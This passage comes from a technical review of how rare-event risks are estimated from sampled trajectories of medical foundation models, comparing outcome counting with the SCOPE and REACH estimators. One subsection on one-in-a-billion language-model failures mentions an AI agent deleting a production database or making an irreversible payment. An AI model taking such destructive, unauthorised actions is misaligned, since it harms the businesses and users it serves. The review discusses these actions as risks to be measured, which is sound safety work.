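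Ties at zero would produce this pattern, because they would leave the top of the list well ordered and the bottom unordered. Waxler and colleagues suggest that such rare outcomes may need more trajectories, and AUROC improved when they added some. But sampling is unlikely to be the only cause of Comet's losses. Among patients treated for high cholesterol, Comet also trailed in forecasting chronic heart failure within three years, by 0.920 to 0.945. In that test 39% of patients had the event and Comet used 80 trajectories, so almost all patients at real risk would have had at least one hit.

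### What the Brier score and log loss register

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower is better. Let Y be 1 if the patient has the event, and suppose the model is correct, so that the real probability r equals p. The trajectories have no influence on the real outcome, so the variances of Y and M/K add up:

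$$E\left[\left(\frac{M}{K}-Y\right)^2\right]=p(1-p)+\frac{p(1-p)}{K}=p(1-p)\left(1+\frac1K\right)$$

A forecaster who knew p exactly would have an expected score of p(1 − p). Counting K trajectories makes this worse by a fraction 1/K, which is 5% for 20 trajectories and 1% for 100. The fraction is the same for a coin toss and a one-in-a-million event. Ferro shows in *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts* that the expected score still exceeds that of an infinite ensemble by an amount proportional to 1/K under the weaker assumptions that the data are stationary and the ensemble members interchangeable.

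The Brier score therefore changes little even when counting makes the ranking much worse. For the two patients in Solo and colleagues' appendix, counting with 100 trajectories reduces the ranking score from 1 to 0.54 but makes the expected Brier score only 1% worse. The Brier score also differs little between good and bad forecasts of rare events. In Solo and colleagues' test on hospital deaths, counting with 100 trajectories had a Brier score of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.925. Predicting the prevalence of 1.85% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.018, although it would not rank the patients at all.

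The error from counting trajectories can outweigh the benefit of individual forecasts. Suppose half of a large group of patients have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and half have a risk of 1 in 10,000. Giving each patient their exact risk instead of the group average improves the Brier score by the variance of the risks, about 0.0000002. Estimating each risk from 100 trajectories worsens the score by about 0.0000055, or 27 times as much, so the hospital would get a better Brier score by giving everyone the average.

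Both quantities are so small that they hardly show in ordinary reports of forecast quality. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* notes that the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a simple reference forecast, changes little as an ensemble grows beyond 30 to 50 members. Users who face large losses and can protect themselves cheaply may still gain a lot from a much larger ensemble, because protection is worth buying even when the probability of a loss is low.

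*Log loss*, at the other extreme, gives a forecast of q a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The penalty is infinite when an event follows an estimate of zero, and one such case makes the average for the whole dataset infinite. With a correct model and K trajectories per patient, the chance of such a case for a patient with risk p is p(1 − p)^K. Among 43,047 patients (the number in Solo and colleagues' study) with a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, about 43 would have the event. With 100 trajectories per patient, about 39 of those 43 would have had an estimate of zero.

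The usual fix is to smooth the estimates so that none is exactly zero. Replacing M/K with (M + 1)/(K + 2), the average under the flat prior from the previous section, turns zero hits in 100 into about 1%. Log loss is then finite but still poor. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it is about ten times the log loss of the exact probability, because the forecaster keeps forecasting 1% for an event that almost never happens. A prior centered on the true average risk brings log loss close to its best value.

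Neither kind of smoothing changes the ranking of patients or the AUROC, because both give the same risk to all patients with the same number of hits and a higher risk to those with more. A hospital could therefore report an excellent log loss on a rare outcome while giving nearly every patient the same risk.

Log loss can mislead even when no estimate is zero. Some weather forecasters fit a normal curve to the ensemble, which gives every outcome some probability. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which uses another name for log loss, shows that a curve fitted to a small ensemble still has a worse expected score than the distribution the ensemble came from. A large ensemble built from past weather records can therefore score better than a smaller one from a physical model. The paper derives a correction for the normal curve.

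Breaking the ties requires information that differs between the patients with no hits. When none of the 50 ensemble members had more than 50 mm of rain, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson ranked the forecasts by the average rainfall across members, so an average of 15 mm ranked above an average of 1 mm. This raised AUROC almost to the area under the fitted curve. A medical forecaster could try the same approach, for instance by ranking a patient with no simulated deaths but many simulated transfers to intensive care above one whose simulated futures are all uneventful.

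### Whether the noise averages out

The errors cancel in population totals over many patients, as the previous section showed. Waxler and colleagues checked Comet's population rates by simulating 25 one-year trajectories for each of 20,000 patients. How often each diagnosis, drug, laboratory test and procedure occurred in the simulated years agreed strongly with how often it occurred in the same patients' real records. Pairs of events also occurred together about as often as in reality.

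The typical gap for the largest model was a factor of about 1.9 for diagnoses and 1.6 for drugs. Part of that gap probably comes from the small number of cases in the real records, since 20,000 patients would have only about two cases of an event with an average probability of 1 in 10,000.

The same trajectories are almost useless for forecasting that event in a particular patient. Even a patient with ten times the average risk would have no hits in 25 trajectories 97.5% of the time. The other 19,999 patients' trajectories reduce the error in the average, but only more trajectories from this patient's history can reduce the error in this patient's forecast. Averaging ten separate forecasts of 100 trajectories each would help as much as a single forecast with K = 1,000.

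Errors in patients' estimates affect AUROC differently from a total, even though AUROC is an average over many pairs of patients. In a total, an overestimate for one patient offsets an underestimate for another, but in a ranking both errors tend to put patients in the wrong place. A tie also loses half a point wherever the correct order would have earned a full one. If the model's probabilities are correct, ranking patients by p gives the highest possible expected AUROC, so random error in the estimates can only lower it.

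In the earlier example of a large group, half the patients have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and half have a risk of 1 in 10,000. Ranking them by their exact risks gives an AUROC of 0.70. It is below 1 because most high-risk patients never have the event and a few low-risk patients do. Ranking them by counts from 100 trajectories gives 0.52. Testing ten times as many patients would measure this AUROC more precisely, but it would still be close to 0.52.

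## How many trajectories forecasters generate, and what more would cost

Medical forecasters usually generate between 20 and 100 trajectories per patient. Generating more would reduce sampling error, and a million per patient would be enough to estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%. Whether forecasters could generate many more depends on how much compute each trajectory takes, how rare the event is and how many people need a forecast.

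### The numbers in use

Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, generate 20 trajectories per patient with models trained on MIMIC-IV. Their main experiment compared 25 models (five training methods with five random seeds each), so each extra trajectory per patient would have meant generating 25 more. For two of their four measures, they flag a patient when the estimated risk reaches 50%. Estimates from 20 trajectories move in steps of five percentage points, which does little harm at that level.

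Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, generated 50 trajectories per patient from a model of New York hospital records. To save computation, they tested this on only 5,000 randomly chosen cases per task. The rarest outcome they forecast this way, bypass surgery within a year of a coronary artery disease diagnosis, occurred in 4.27% of patients.

For Comet, Waxler and colleagues vary K with the task, from 20 for length of stay to 80 for complications of diabetes. ARES uses at least 100, which Solo and colleagues describe as a standard number.

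The usable K can be smaller than stated because some trajectories run out of tokens before the horizon. Placidi and colleagues discard these, while Pang and colleagues replace trajectories that end too early. Comet's general formula keeps an unfinished trajectory if the event has already happened and drops it otherwise. This rule lowers K and also pushes the estimate up, because it counts unfinished trajectories only when they contain the event.

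Weather forecasters use similar numbers. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) reports that the largest ensembles then in use had 100 members and that 1,000 to 10,000 were infeasible with physics-based models. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) generates 7,424 members, each covering 15 days, with an emulator, a neural network that replaces the physics-based model and needs a small fraction of the computation. The events of interest include heat waves more than three standard deviations above the local average, which would have a probability of about 1 in 740 if temperatures followed a normal distribution.

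Climate researchers study even rarer events. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) examine heat waves that occur at most once in a thousand years, and use 400 simulated summers as one baseline. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) analyzes 10,560 years of weather from an emulator.

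The gap is widest for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. If each query gets one answer, K is the number of queries.

| Forecast | K | Event and its probability | Expected count | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
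| Hospital patients, Placidi and colleagues | 20 | Death in hospital, 1.85% | 0.37 | 69% |
| Heart patients, Pang and colleagues | 50 | Bypass surgery within a year, 4.27% | 2.1 | 11% |
| Outpatients, Waxler and colleagues | 60 | First diagnosis of alcohol use disorder within two years, 0.3% | 0.18 | 84% |
| Hospital patients, ARES | 100 | Death in hospital, 1.85% | 1.85 | 15% |
| Conventional weather ensemble | 50 | Three-standard-deviation heat, 0.135% | 0.07 | 93% |
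| Emulated weather ensemble | 7,424 | Three-standard-deviation heat, 0.135% | 10 | 0.004% |
| Climate model, Lancelin and colleagues | 400 | Once-in-1,000-years heat wave, 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Emulated climate | 10,560 | Once-in-10,000-years event, 0.01% | 1.1 | 35% |
| Language-model test | 1,000 | One-in-a-billion failure | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |

The medical rows use prevalence, so they describe a patient of average risk. The death rate in the first row comes from the ARES evaluation, which used a later release of the same database. Only the large emulated weather ensemble has an expected count above about 2, and an expected count of 2 still means a relative error of about 70%.

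### One failure in a billion

The developer of a widely used language model can't safely ignore a one-in-a-billion risk the way a patient can, because the developer is responsible for every run. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give examples of failures that would matter even once, such as an agent deleting a company's production database or making an irreversible payment. They point out that more than a billion people could be running agents at the same time.

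Failures across many runs can be calculated in the same way as hits among trajectories. If each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, a billion runs will produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. At a billion runs a day, the developer should expect about 365 failures a year. A test of 1,000 runs would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing any.

If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability p, which still allows up to three million failures a day. If the developer wants no more than one expected failure a year, p can be at most 1 in 365 billion. Showing this by counting would take about 1.1 trillion runs without a failure, or three years of the model's entire traffic.

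Failures may also be concentrated in a few queries. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Suppose one query in a million has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and all the others have zero. The average is one in a billion, but a test set of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one. If it includes none, sampling each query a million times would still find no failures, so the tester needs more queries as well as more answers.

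Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test instead of waiting for failures. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts covered 100 times as many queries as the test, which is still far fewer than billions of queries.

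Even for researchers who study such failures, checking a new estimation method against direct counts quickly becomes impractical. Yang and colleagues built test events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. But they needed so many repeated estimates that they could test only two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

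### What happened when Comet used more trajectories

Comet provides the most direct evidence on how much a larger K improves medical forecasts. It comes in three sizes, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest, Comet-L, was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about twelve passes through its training records.

Waxler and colleagues used about 5,000 patients for each of the six first diagnoses discussed in the previous section, and started each simulation from the end of a randomly chosen outpatient visit between 2020 and 2022. A random group of 5,000 might contain only 15 people who go on to develop alcohol use disorder, so they oversampled patients who developed each disease until they had about 500, then weighted the results to match the real rates.

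| Disease | Prevalence | Expected count, K = 60 | AUROC, Comet-L | AUROC, best purpose-built model | PR-AUC, Comet-L | PR-AUC, best purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.3% | 0.18 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Dementia | 0.6% | 0.36 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.152 | 0.106 |
| Asthma | 0.8% | 0.48 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| Heart attack | 1.0% | 0.60 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
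| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1.1% | 0.66 | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.3% | 0.78 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.184 | 0.125 |

If ties at zero are lowering Comet-L's AUROC, they should lower it less for more common diseases. Its AUROC did compare best with the purpose-built models on the two most common diseases. But it trailed them by more on heart attack, the third most common, than on any other disease, which does not fit this explanation.

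The three sizes of Comet also give mixed evidence. AUROC for heart attack was about 0.80 at every size, as one might expect if too few trajectories were limiting it. For dementia, AUROC rose from 0.893 with the smallest model to 0.921 with the largest, even though K stayed at 60. Some of the error therefore came from the models' own probabilities, and more trajectories from the smaller models would not have removed it.

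Waxler and colleagues then varied K for Comet-L on three groups of tasks: the six new diagnoses, complications in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the events of a single emergency visit. Scores rose steadily with K in all three groups and began to flatten from about 64 trajectories, to varying degrees. The new diagnoses were the most sensitive to K, possibly because most patients were unlikely to get them.

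With 64 trajectories, the expected count for an average patient was about 2 to 25 for the cholesterol group's complications, but 0.2 to 0.8 for the new diagnoses. For a patient with a modelled risk of 1%, the estimate would have a relative error of 124%.

### Why a plateau in AUROC does not mean accurate risks

AUROC can stop improving long before the estimates for individual patients become accurate. Take an invented population in which 10% of patients have a risk of 10% and the other 90% have a risk of 0.1%. The overall prevalence is 1.09%, close to Comet's rates for heart attack and chronic lung disease. If the model's probabilities are correct, counting gives:

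| K | AUROC | Relative error at a risk of 10% | Relative error at a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.859 | 67% | 707% |
| 64 | 0.912 | 38% | 395% |
| 1,000 | 0.913 | 9% | 100% |
| No sampling error | 0.913 | 0 | 0 |

AUROC improves a lot between 20 and 64 trajectories and hardly improves after that. About 92% of cases come from the high-risk group, so AUROC depends mostly on separating that group from everyone else. With 64 trajectories, a high-risk patient gets 6.4 hits on average, while 94% of low-risk patients get none and therefore an estimate of zero. The remaining low-risk patients get an estimate of at least 1.6%, more than fifteen times their real risk.

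AUROC also changes little with differences in risk within the low-risk group. Suppose half of those patients have a risk of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, a tenfold difference that could decide who gets a scan. A forecast that separated the two halves perfectly would gain less than 0.01 in AUROC over one that treated them alike, because so few cases come from either half.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the estimates, so halving every patient's estimated risk would leave it unchanged. A hospital that only wants to pick out the riskiest tenth of its patients could reasonably stop at 64 trajectories in this example. It would need many more to compare a patient's risk with the harm of a treatment.

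### The cost for a hospital

Solo and colleagues measured how much computing time it takes to generate trajectories with ETHOS-ARES. Training the model took just under 192 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Running the original software on eight A100 processors for an hour produced 22,395 of the 4,304,700 trajectories they needed (100 for each of 43,047 patients). At that rate, the full set would have taken about 1,537 GPU-hours, or eight times as much as training.

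They then cut the computing time by a factor of about nine, mainly by storing the intermediate results for tokens the model had already processed, a standard technique called KV caching. Without it, the program repeats much of the same computation for every new token. When a timeline is longer than the model's context window, the window has to shift, and each shift makes the stored results unusable. They therefore moved the window 64 tokens at a time, which preserved most of the saving. The full set of simulations then took about 165 GPU-hours, less than training took.

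That works out at 0.14 seconds of GPU time per timeline. If the cost grows in proportion to K, the numbers of trajectories required by the formula for relative error would cost:

| Modelled risk | Relative error | K | GPU time per patient | GPU-hours for 43,047 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9,900 | 23 minutes | 16,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 3,996 | 9 minutes | 6,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99,900 | 3.8 hours | 164,000 |
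| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 39,996 | 1.5 hours | 65,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 999,900 | 38 hours | 1,645,000 |

The forecasts in the last row would take more than 8,000 times as much compute as training the model. A thousand GPUs would need 69 days to produce one forecast for each patient. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $3.3 million.

For a single patient, the same row would cost $76, much less than many hospital tests, and the trajectories can run in parallel if speed matters. So K can be much larger when a doctor has one difficult case and a particular rare outcome in mind. Screening everyone costs far more, and so does monitoring. Solo and colleagues mention intensive care, where doctors may need new estimates often and quickly. With hourly updates, the last row would require 38 GPUs per patient. The second row, which accepts a relative error of 50% at a risk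 of 1 in 1,000, would require one GPU for every six patients.

A hospital might try to save money by simulating a few futures for everyone and many more only for patients who get a hit. This works poorly for rare events because the first round misses most of the patients it is meant to find. With 100 trajectories, a patient with a risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting no hits and so never reaching the second round. A first round of 1,000 would still miss 37% of such patients, and running it for the whole group would cost about as much as running 100 with the original software.

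These figures are all for stays that end at discharge or death. Longer horizons usually need longer trajectories. For its two-year forecasts, Comet first generated up to 2,000 tokens per trajectory, and Waxler and colleagues then made up to two more attempts to reach the two-year mark.

### Cheaper trajectories

The computation needed per trajectory can be reduced, as the ninefold saving shows. All of a patient's trajectories start from the same history, so a program can process that history once and use the result for all of them. Using one pool of trajectories to forecast thirty outcomes also cuts the computation per forecast thirtyfold, although the rarest outcome determines how large the pool has to be.

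With nine times as many trajectories, a forecaster can cut the relative error for the same event only by a factor of three, the square root of nine, but can estimate events about nine times rarer with the same relative error. Chandak and colleagues are therefore right that counting is poorly suited to rare outcomes, but as better software and hardware allow more trajectories, counting can estimate rarer events.

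Weather emulators have done the most to increase the number of trajectories forecasters can generate. Lancelin and colleagues say they run up to 10,000 times as fast as traditional models. Going from 50 members to 7,424 reduces the relative error in the estimated probability of a 1% event from 141% to 12%. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) reports that the larger ensemble contained heat extremes that conventional 50-member ensembles missed. Even so, a 1-in-10,000 event would be absent from all 7,424 members almost half the time.

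All the members of a forecast begin from nearly the same state of the atmosphere, so they can show how likely extreme heat is over the next two weeks, but not how often it occurs over centuries. Adding members does not solve this, because estimating the long-term frequency takes longer simulations from many more starting dates. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* makes this point about its own ensemble, and adds that limited computing resources may rule out producing and analyzing huge ensembles for every point on a global grid.

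An emulator can also have the wrong probabilities. Lancelin and colleagues compared 50,000 runs of an emulator with 50,000 runs of PlaSim, the simplified climate model it had learned to imitate. The emulator gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that recur every few decades. For France, it was correct only at a return period of about 2,000 years, where the two models' curves happened to cross. For estimating long-term frequencies, 400 runs of PlaSim itself were more useful than the emulator's 50,000. They were accurate for events as rare as about once in 50 years, which are expected to occur 8 times in 400 runs.

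Computation is getting cheaper, but slowly compared with the increase in trajectories that rare events require. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys four times as many trajectories after four years, which halves the relative error. At that rate, going from 100 trajectories per patient to a million on a fixed budget would take about 27 years. Methods that need fewer trajectories for the same accuracy could achieve some of that gain in accuracy with the hardware a hospital already has.

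## Using the probabilities the model computes at each step

The argument against counting depends on a fifth premise, that the model offers no better way to get the probability. A program can't read the probability of a later event directly from the model, because the model only computes probabilities for the next event. To find the chance that the tenth token records a death, the program has to account for every possible sequence of the nine tokens before it.

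### Why an exact answer is out of reach

Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, sort questions about the future of a sequence into five types and work out how fast the cost of an exact answer grows. In the table, V is the number of items in the vocabulary and T is the number of steps:

| Question | Growth in next-step computations |
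|---|---|
| Which event comes next? | 1 |
| Which event comes exactly T steps from now? | $V^{T-1}$ |
| Does event a first occur at step T? | $(V-1)^{T-1}$ |
| Does a occur before b, checking T steps ahead? | $(V-2)^{T}$ |
| Does a occur exactly n times in T steps? | $\binom{T}{n}(V-1)^{T-n}$ |

The chance that an event occurs within a horizon is the sum of the chances that it first occurs at each step up to the horizon. One of the models that Boyd and colleagues tested predicts which of 88 phone apps a person will open next. Finding the exact chance that the person first opens a given app at the tenth step would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ computations, or 9,000 years at a million computations per second.

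Simpler models avoid this growth. In a Markov chain, the next-step probabilities depend only on the current event, so a program can merge all the paths that have reached the same event. The number of operations is then proportional to TV², or about 77,000 for ten steps and 88 apps. A neural network's next-step probabilities depend on the whole history, so a program cannot merge paths this way. Boyd and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

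A program can also add up the probabilities of only the most probable paths. The total is always too low, and the shortfall is large when the probability is spread over many paths. In a character-by-character model of Shakespeare's text, the number of paths needed to cover even half the probability grew exponentially with path length.

Forecasters therefore have to sample trajectories, but they can estimate risk without counting outcomes. At each step of a simulation, the program draws one token using the probabilities the model computed, then discards those probabilities. Suppose neither of two patients dies in any of 100 trajectories, but the model gave death a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step for one patient and 1 in a million for the other. Counting gives both patients a risk of zero, even though the model computed these different probabilities thousands of times. Solo and colleagues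 propose two estimators that use the discarded probabilities.

### Adding up the chances along an ordinary trajectory

Write h_t for the next-step probability of the event at step t, given the patient's history and the simulated events before that step. The first estimator is SCOPE, the Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates. It uses the same trajectories as counting, but scores each one by adding up the values of h_t until the event occurs or the horizon runs out:

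$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{\min(T_E,T_O)}h_t$$

The forecast is the average of S over the K trajectories.

In the invented ward from the first section, the trajectories "test, test, death" and "test, test, discharge" both score 0.03, because both patients went through three steps that each had a 1% chance of death. Counting would score them 1 and 0.

To see that SCOPE is unbiased, split p into the chance that the event first occurs at step 1, the chance that it first occurs at step 2, and so on. Let A_t be 1 if a trajectory reaches step t within the horizon and without the event, and 0 otherwise. Let X_t be the token drawn at step t, and O the event's token. Once a trajectory has reached step t, the draw produces the event with probability h_t, so replacing the result of the draw with h_t leaves the average unchanged:

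$$p=\sum_t E\left[A_t\,\mathbf{1}\{X_t=O\}\right]=\sum_t E\left[A_t\,h_t\right]=E[S]$$

In the ward, each step has a 10% chance of ending the stay by discharge or death, so a stay lasts ten steps on average. Ten steps at 0.01 each give an average score of 0.10, which is the exact risk of death.

A sum of probabilities can exceed 1. If a trajectory passes through three steps with a 50% chance of the event at each, its score is 1.5. Capping the scores at 1 would make them valid probabilities but might bias the estimator.

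### Forbidding the event

The second estimator is REACH, short for Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards. At each step, the program records h_t, sets the event's probability to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they again add up to 1. It then draws the next token from those. The event can never occur in such a trajectory, and the score is the chance that it would have occurred somewhere along the way:

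$$R=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T_E}(1-h_t)$$

Each factor 1 − h_t is the chance that the event does not happen at step t, and the product is the chance that it does not happen at any step on this path. In the ward example, the path "test, test, discharge" has a score of 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.0297.

The proof that REACH is unbiased compares two probabilities for the same path. Let x be any complete path without the event, and let P(x) be its probability in ordinary simulation. When the program forbids the event, it divides the probability of each drawn token by 1 − h_t, so the path's new probability is

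$$Q(x)=\frac{P(x)}{\prod_t(1-h_t)}$$

Multiply both sides by the product and add up over all paths without the event. The ordinary probabilities of these paths add up to 1 − p, so

$$1-p=\sum_x P(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\prod_t(1-h_t)=E_Q\left[\prod_t(1-h_t)\right]$$

where E_Q is the average over trajectories with the event forbidden. The average of R is therefore p.

The formula for R is wrong for ordinary trajectories. If a program used it in the ward without forbidding death, and stopped each trajectory when the patient died, the average score would be 9.2% instead of 10%, because deaths would cut some trajectories short. Solo and colleagues raise this problem in discussing *Integrating Genomics into Multimodal EHR Foundation Models* (2025), in which Amar and colleagues computed risks from the event's probability at each step. They say Amar and colleagues did not specify whether the event could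 occur in the simulated paths. The method is biased if it could, and equivalent to REACH otherwise.

### How much variance each method removes

Suppose a program simulates a trajectory with the event forbidden, then goes back over it and tosses a coin at each step that lands heads with probability h_t. Let B be 1 if any coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. For a given trajectory, B is 1 with probability R. Over all trajectories, it is 1 with probability p, just like a hit in counting, so its variance is p(1 − p). The law of total variance divides this into the variance that comes from the choice of trajectory and the variance that comes from the coins:

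$$p(1-p)=\operatorname{Var}(R)+E\left[R(1-R)\right]$$

REACH uses R directly instead of tossing the coins, which removes the second term from the variance. That term cannot be negative because R lies between 0 and 1, so REACH never has a higher variance than counting with the same K. The two variances are equal only if every path makes the event either certain or impossible.

REACH never has a higher variance than SCOPE either. Its score can be written as a sum of the same next-step probabilities, with each one reduced by the chance that the patient has escaped the event so far:

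$$R=\sum_t h_t\prod_{s<t}(1-h_s)$$

For rare events, these chances of escape are usually close to 1, so the two scores are nearly equal. In the ward, the variance of one trajectory's score is 0.09 for counting, 0.009 for SCOPE and 0.0074 for REACH. Ten SCOPE trajectories, or eight or nine REACH trajectories, are as accurate as 100 trajectories scored by counting.

SCOPE has no guarantee against doing worse than counting. It has a lower variance when the average of S(S − 1) is negative, which is always true of a possible event if no score exceeds 1. One might hope that it would also hold for any sufficiently rare event, but Solo and colleagues give a counterexample. A trajectory either ends at once or goes on to toss a fair coin up to three times, stopping at the first head, and the event is a head. Among trajectories that reach the coin, the scores are:

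| Tosses | Chance | Counting score | SCOPE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tail, head | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail, tail, head | 1/8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tail, tail, tail | 1/8 | 0 | 1.5 |

Counting and SCOPE both have an average score of 7/8, but the average squared score is 14/16 for counting and 15/16 for SCOPE, so SCOPE has the higher variance. If 999 in 1,000 trajectories end immediately, the event has a probability of 0.000875, and SCOPE's variance is still about 7% higher than that of counting. This remains true if the event is even rarer. REACH gives every trajectory that reaches the coin a score of 7/8, and its variance is 12.5% lower than that of counting.

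In their hospital tests, Solo and colleagues found no SCOPE scores above 1 among 100 trajectories for each of 43,047 patients, in either of two tasks. In a simulated Markov chain, SCOPE had higher variance than counting only when the event's probability was above about 0.8. The counterexample therefore seems to matter little for most rare outcomes, though an event that becomes very likely once a patient deteriorates could produce the same pattern.

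*On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (Boyd, 2024) derives the counterpart of SCOPE for events in continuous time and gives the same warning. Boyd notes that a forecaster can compute both this estimate and the counting estimate from one set of trajectories, then keep the one with the lower sample variance. That rule can fail badly for rare events, because when there are no hits, the counting estimate and its sample variance are both zero, and the forecaster would keep the estimate of zero. Checking whether any SCOPE scores exceed 1 is safer.

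### Two events with the same probability

How much REACH helps depends on how the event comes about. Take two events that both have a probability of about 0.001.

The first event can strike at any time. A trajectory has 100 steps, and at every one of them the event has a chance of 0.00001, whatever has happened before. Every REACH trajectory then has the same score:

$$R=1-(1-0.00001)^{100}=0.0009995$$

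This is exactly p, so a single trajectory gives the answer with no sampling error. SCOPE comes close, because it scores 0.001 unless the event cuts the trajectory short, and the relative error of a single trajectory is 1.8%. Counting would need about three million trajectories to reach the same relative error.

The second event can only follow a precursor. The precursor occurs in 0.2% of trajectories, and the event then has a 50% chance at the next step. A REACH trajectory scores 0.5 if it contains the precursor and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

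$$0.002\times0.5^2-0.001^2=0.000499$$

The variance for counting is 0.000999, about twice as large. With 100 trajectories, 82% of REACH forecasts are still zero, because none of the trajectories contains the precursor. The smallest forecast above zero is 0.5%, five times the true probability.

Other events fall between these two. In the table, p is 0.001 in every row, and K is 100:

| Chance of the precursor | Chance of the event after it | Relative error of REACH | REACH forecasts of zero | Counted trajectories needed to match |
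|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no precursor needed) | 0.001 | 0 | 0% | No finite number |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 30% | 0.003% | 11,100 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 223% | 82% | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 316% | 90% | 100 |

In the last row, the precursor makes the event certain, and REACH is no better than counting. When the precursor is fairly rare, the variance of REACH is roughly the variance of counting multiplied by the probability of the event given the precursor.

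Solo and colleagues call this property *spontaneity* and define it, in a Markov chain, as the share of states from which the event can come next. They built chains in which the event always had a probability of 0.5, and varied the number of states that could lead to it. As spontaneity rose, the variance of counting stayed the same, while the variances of SCOPE and REACH fell toward zero.

The definition does not carry over directly to a transformer. A transformer normally gives every token at least a tiny probability at every step, so every event would strictly count as fully spontaneous. In practice, the number of trajectories needed depends on how much R varies from one path to another. A few are enough if a patient's risk is much the same in all the simulated futures. But if nearly all the risk comes from one unlikely course of illness, the forecaster still has to keep sampling until a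 trajectory follows that course.

The same difference determines whether REACH can distinguish two low risks. For the earlier patients with risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, counting events in 100 trajectories gave a ranking score of 0.54. If both patients face a constant risk at every step, one REACH trajectory per patient always ranks them correctly. If the event can only follow a precursor that makes it 50% likely, 100 REACH trajectories raise the score only to 0.58.

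### Tests on hospital records

Solo and colleagues added both estimators to the ETHOS-ARES software and tested them on two outcomes from MIMIC-IV, death in hospital and admission to intensive care. For each patient, they simulated 100 ordinary trajectories, which they used for both counting and SCOPE, and another 100 with the outcome forbidden for REACH. To see how AUROC changed with K, they drew smaller sets from the 100 trajectories, repeated this 40 times for each size and averaged the results.

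| | Death in hospital | Admission to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1.85% | 15.44% |
| AUROC, 100 counted trajectories | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| SCOPE trajectories needed to match | 11 | 89 |
| REACH trajectories needed to match | 10 | 82 |
| Largest number of counted trajectories that one SCOPE or REACH trajectory outperformed | 40 | 4 |

Scoring one trajectory with either SCOPE or REACH ranked patients by risk of death better than counting deaths across 40 trajectories. A patient of average risk has a 47% chance of having no deaths among 40 trajectories, and so ties at zero with many others. SCOPE and REACH scores almost never tie, and even the first few steps of a trajectory include the model's estimate of how likely the patient is to die soon.

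The saving for intensive care was much smaller, and Solo and colleagues give two reasons. First, a death can come suddenly, so the model gives it some probability throughout a stay. Doctors usually send a patient to intensive care because of earlier signs that are already in the record, so the path largely determines whether the admission will happen. Second, intensive care is the more common outcome, so ties are less of a problem for counting. Since the two outcomes differ in both ways, the experiment cannot separate the effect of spontaneity from that of rarity.

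The probabilities were almost as accurate with fewer trajectories. The Brier score for deaths was 0.016 for the new methods with 10 or 11 trajectories and 0.015 for counting with 100, and the difference was statistically significant only for SCOPE. The new methods' calibration curves were also no worse than those from counting, though Solo and colleagues drew them with all 100 trajectories.

These results are good evidence against the fifth premise, at least for deaths in hospital. The same trained model ranked patients just as well with a tenth of the simulation. But AUROC can level off long before individual risk estimates are accurate, and Solo and colleagues did not measure the relative error of each patient's estimate or test any outcome rarer than 1.85%. Going by the arithmetic, the reduction in simulation could be far larger for a spontaneous event with a probability of 1 in 10,000,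 and close to nothing for one that depends on a rare precursor.

### Restricted sampling on other sequences

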